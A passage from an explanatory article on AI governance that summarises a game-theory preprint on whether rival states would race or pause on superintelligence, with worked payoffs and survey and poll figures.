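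He also concedes that his small group of founders would be unjust to most of the world's population. Even if the members never quarrelled, people outside the project could end up like the islanders of the New Hebrides, whose nationality and land rights Britain and France settled to suit each other.

Other researchers doubt that governments need to share a system. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each state's own interests. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. The outcome depends on how large the leader's advantage is, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is and, above all, how bad the catastrophe would be.

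In a simplified version, two states are evenly matched, a safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C. If both pause, each keeps an even chance of a safe victory later, worth 0.5. A state that races alone has an 85 percent chance of a safe victory and a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing together is better than racing alone if C is above about 2.3, which means a state must see catastrophe as more than twice as bad as victory is good. But a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, since it faces the risk of catastrophe either way.

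Self-interest can support a pause between equals, but only if each state believes that the other will pause too. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". In another, which they call "Subversion", the leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it. They find that if the catastrophe is bad enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. Neither would then want to seek sole control, even of an immensely valuable technology, because the attempt would be too dangerous.

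The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its result depends on how governments judge the danger. The researchers chose the 15 per cent figure based on surveys whose results range from a median of about 5 per cent for human extinction to 31 per cent for bad or extremely bad outcomes. They also cite polls as evidence that concern is rising, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

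Governments may weigh the risk differently from the public. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", and Bessent said the next day that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, it would be easier to persuade its government to accept a pause than an American majority in a joint project.
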